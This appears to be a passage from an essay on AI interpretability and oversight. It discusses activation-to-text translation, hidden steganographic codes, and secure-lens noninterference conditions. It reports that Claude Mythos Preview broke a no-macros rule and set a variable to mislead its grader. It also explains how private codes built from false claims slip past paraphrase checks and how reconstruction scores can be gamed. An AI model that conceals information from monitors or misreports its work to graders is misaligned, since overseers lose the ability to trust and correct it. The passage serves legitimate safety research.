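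Rounding each concept to yes or no closes this channel, but accuracy falls if the later stage was relying on it. The size of the drop shows how much of the model's performance came from something other than the named concepts.

### Codes inside a readable description

The best-known case of hiding comes from images. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched examples. Its training rewards it when a photograph turned into a map and back looks like the original. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the recovered photographs contained details, such as skylights on a roof, that were not visible on the map. The system had stored them in the map as faint, high-frequency variations in color that people don't notice. The round trip was good because of information that no map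 reader could use.

Nobody designed this code. It arose because a map doesn't show enough detail to rebuild the photograph, and training rewarded any way of supplying the rest. Training a natural language autoencoder creates the same pressure. If a text has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choices can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million activations.

The paraphrasing, shuffling and translation tests showed little sign of such a code in Anthropic's systems, and the small drops in FVE did not grow during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still expect that enough training pressure would eventually produce one.

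Two other changes did lower FVE substantially, and the effect may have grown late in training. One rewrote each explanation to be coherent, which removed claims that contradicted each other. The other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both remove information, so a drop is to be expected. That is reasonable, but the coherence result is still ambiguous, because if a code used false claims as symbols, many would contradict the rest of the text and the rewrite would delete them.

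Such codes occur in small artificial systems. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes verbalizers and reconstructors trained on templated stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation is known. All five runs with standard training developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false claims. In one marketplace run, the code occupied a slot for a fact that the model had not yet read when the activation was recorded. The text in that slot couldn't have been describing the activation, so the verbalizer was using it only to pass information to the reconstructor.

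Giving the texts to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer exposed these codes. With the original reconstructor, flipping a claim in a coded slot noticeably hurt the reconstruction 53 to 89 percent of the time. With the second, this fell to between 8 and 23 percent, while true claims mattered as much as before. Paraphrasing the texts can't expose the codes, because faithful rewordings preserve the false claims, however many times they are repeated, and five false claims with ten options each can carry more than 16 bits.

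These were toy systems writing in fixed templates, so their rate of five in five is weak evidence about larger ones. Denamganaï's similar exchange, however, suggested a private convention in Gemma's system. Paraphrasing and exchanging partners test for different codes, so an overseer would want to use both.

An outside adversary can also introduce a code. In another experiment in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an adversary edited explanations to make them false while keeping their reconstruction scores high. The edits removed about 87 percent of the penalty the explanations would otherwise have received for being false. If the model had been trained to keep the relevant content easy to decode, a probe on its activations could still rank true claims above the false ones 95 percent of the time. For an ordinary model, the figure was 51 percent, about the same as guessing. A reconstruction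 score is therefore an unreliable way to detect lies when someone has a reason to game it.

### Limiting what the unseen part can influence

Instead of translating the residue, one could try to guarantee that it doesn't affect anything important. Databases have a similar need, since some users may see or edit only part of the data. Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic (2009) developed *secure lenses* for this purpose in *Updatable Security Views*. Write s ∼ s′ when two sources agree on everything a given reader is allowed to know, and s ≈ s′ when they agree on all the data that a given editor must not corrupt, with corresponding relations for views. A secure lens has to satisfy two further laws:

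if s ∼ s′, then get(s) ∼ get(s′)

if v ≈ get(s), then put(s, v) ≈ s

The first condition keeps secrets out of the view, and the second keeps an edit to unprotected parts of the view from damaging protected parts of the source. Computer scientists call these conditions *noninterference* because they require that changing one thing has no effect on another.

The second law would protect the model's record of tampering. The put function in an earlier example satisfied both GetPut and PutGet, but when it changed the answer about the cat, it also marked the camera as sound. If the tampering flag counts as protected, that function violates the second law in every tampered state where the overseer changes the answer.

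To control the model's actions, an overseer needs a condition that secure lenses don't include but that has the same form:

if get(s) = get(s′), then action(s) = action(s′)

States that look the same to the overseer would then lead to the same action. The alarm example fails this condition for all four descriptions, because strain 2 triggers the alarm and the other strains don't. A weaker condition would limit how uncertain the overseer can be about the action once they know the description. In the example, knowing the description leaves all 0.918 bits of uncertainty.

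One can enforce the strict condition by discarding the residue. If the model has to choose its action from a state rebuilt from the text alone, the strain can't influence the choice unless the text carries it in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the text before rebuilding the state would block codes in the wording, but not codes made of false claims. The method also has to cover every route from the strain to the action, and a network has many layers and positions. The GPT-4 and attribution-graph results suggest that doing this at present would make the model much less capable.

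Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic build lenses from small parts with known properties and label each piece of data by hand, so they can guarantee that the laws hold by checking the program text. A trained network has no such labels. For now, an overseer can use the laws of secure lenses as requirements for a model, but can only find out by experiment how far the model falls short of them.

### Machines too small to have a name

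The untranslated residue matters most if it contains something dangerous for which people have no concept. Christiano considered this case in 2021, assuming the intended, honest translation was already available. Suppose an AI's plan involves building tiny machines of a kind people have never imagined. The early stages of the plan, translated into human terms, show people in control. But the machines could easily overpower them, and computers built from these machines are steering events.

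Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but tentatively came to think it was probably manageable unless something else went wrong first. He reasoned that events people can't understand cause trouble only through consequences they can understand. For example, if the machines slightly biased seemingly random events in people's brains so that people chose to make more paperclips, people could object without understanding the machines. They would only need to learn that the events were biased toward making paperclips.

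The alarm example supports this on a small scale. An overseer who has never heard of microbes can still ask whether the model will sound the alarm, and a true answer is enough. But the general argument depends on several premises, some less secure than others.

One assumption behind leaving some concepts untranslated is that every harm eventually shows up in terms people already understand. This holds for harms to their safety, freedom or ability to think clearly. It is less certain for harms people would recognize only after learning something new, such as suffering in creatures nobody knew existed. Christiano answers that people who stay safe and keep thinking well will eventually learn about such things, and can leave the judgment to their future selves. That works if the harm can be dealt with later or undone.

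Another premise is that people can detect a bias without understanding its cause. Suppose the machines shift a fifty-fifty event to 51 percent. Someone who knows which pattern to check needs about 15,500 independent events to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Someone who has to check a million possible patterns needs about 95,000 events, roughly six times as many, to have the same chance at the same overall risk. This search works only if the right pattern is on the list. Finding a pattern that nobody has thought of depends on the AI's own knowledge of where the bias leads.

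That knowledge might not exist in a convenient form. The AI may predict only the next few weeks in detail, while the harm takes decades. Christiano replied that an AI that causes trouble with the tiny machines, or could prevent it, must reason abstractly about their long-term effects, and people could ask for a translation of that reasoning. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand why those computers will produce the effect or simulate them, and people could translate that understanding or simulation. His reply seems right for deliberate harm, but translation could not have revealed an accident that no one anticipated, because that is a failure of prediction.

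In practice, the weakest assumption is that such reasoning can be translated. Natural language autoencoders describe what an activation contains at one point, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these autoencoders cannot reveal the algorithms a model carries out or how its representations combine across layers. The texts Denamganaï studied contained nothing about whether a hint had caused an answer, which is a much simpler question about processing.

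The translation must also report the actual consequences. If it infers them from what cameras would show, the machines can defeat it just by corrupting the cameras. Christiano's reply avoids this problem by assuming we already have the intended translation, so it answers the worry about missing concepts but leaves the rest of ontology identification unsolved. It also assumes that people have help from AI about as capable as the system they oversee.

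### How developers use these translations now

Models' written reasoning also leaves out some of the reasoning they do, and the omitted part appears to be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly.

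Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview in which the written output was misleading. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script to indicate that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why. The explanations of its activations described reasoning about a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader. People could check the most important fact in this case because the macro was in the script.

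Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Over the past year it has shifted toward research that could help safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and investigations of misbehavior. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has been tractable. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
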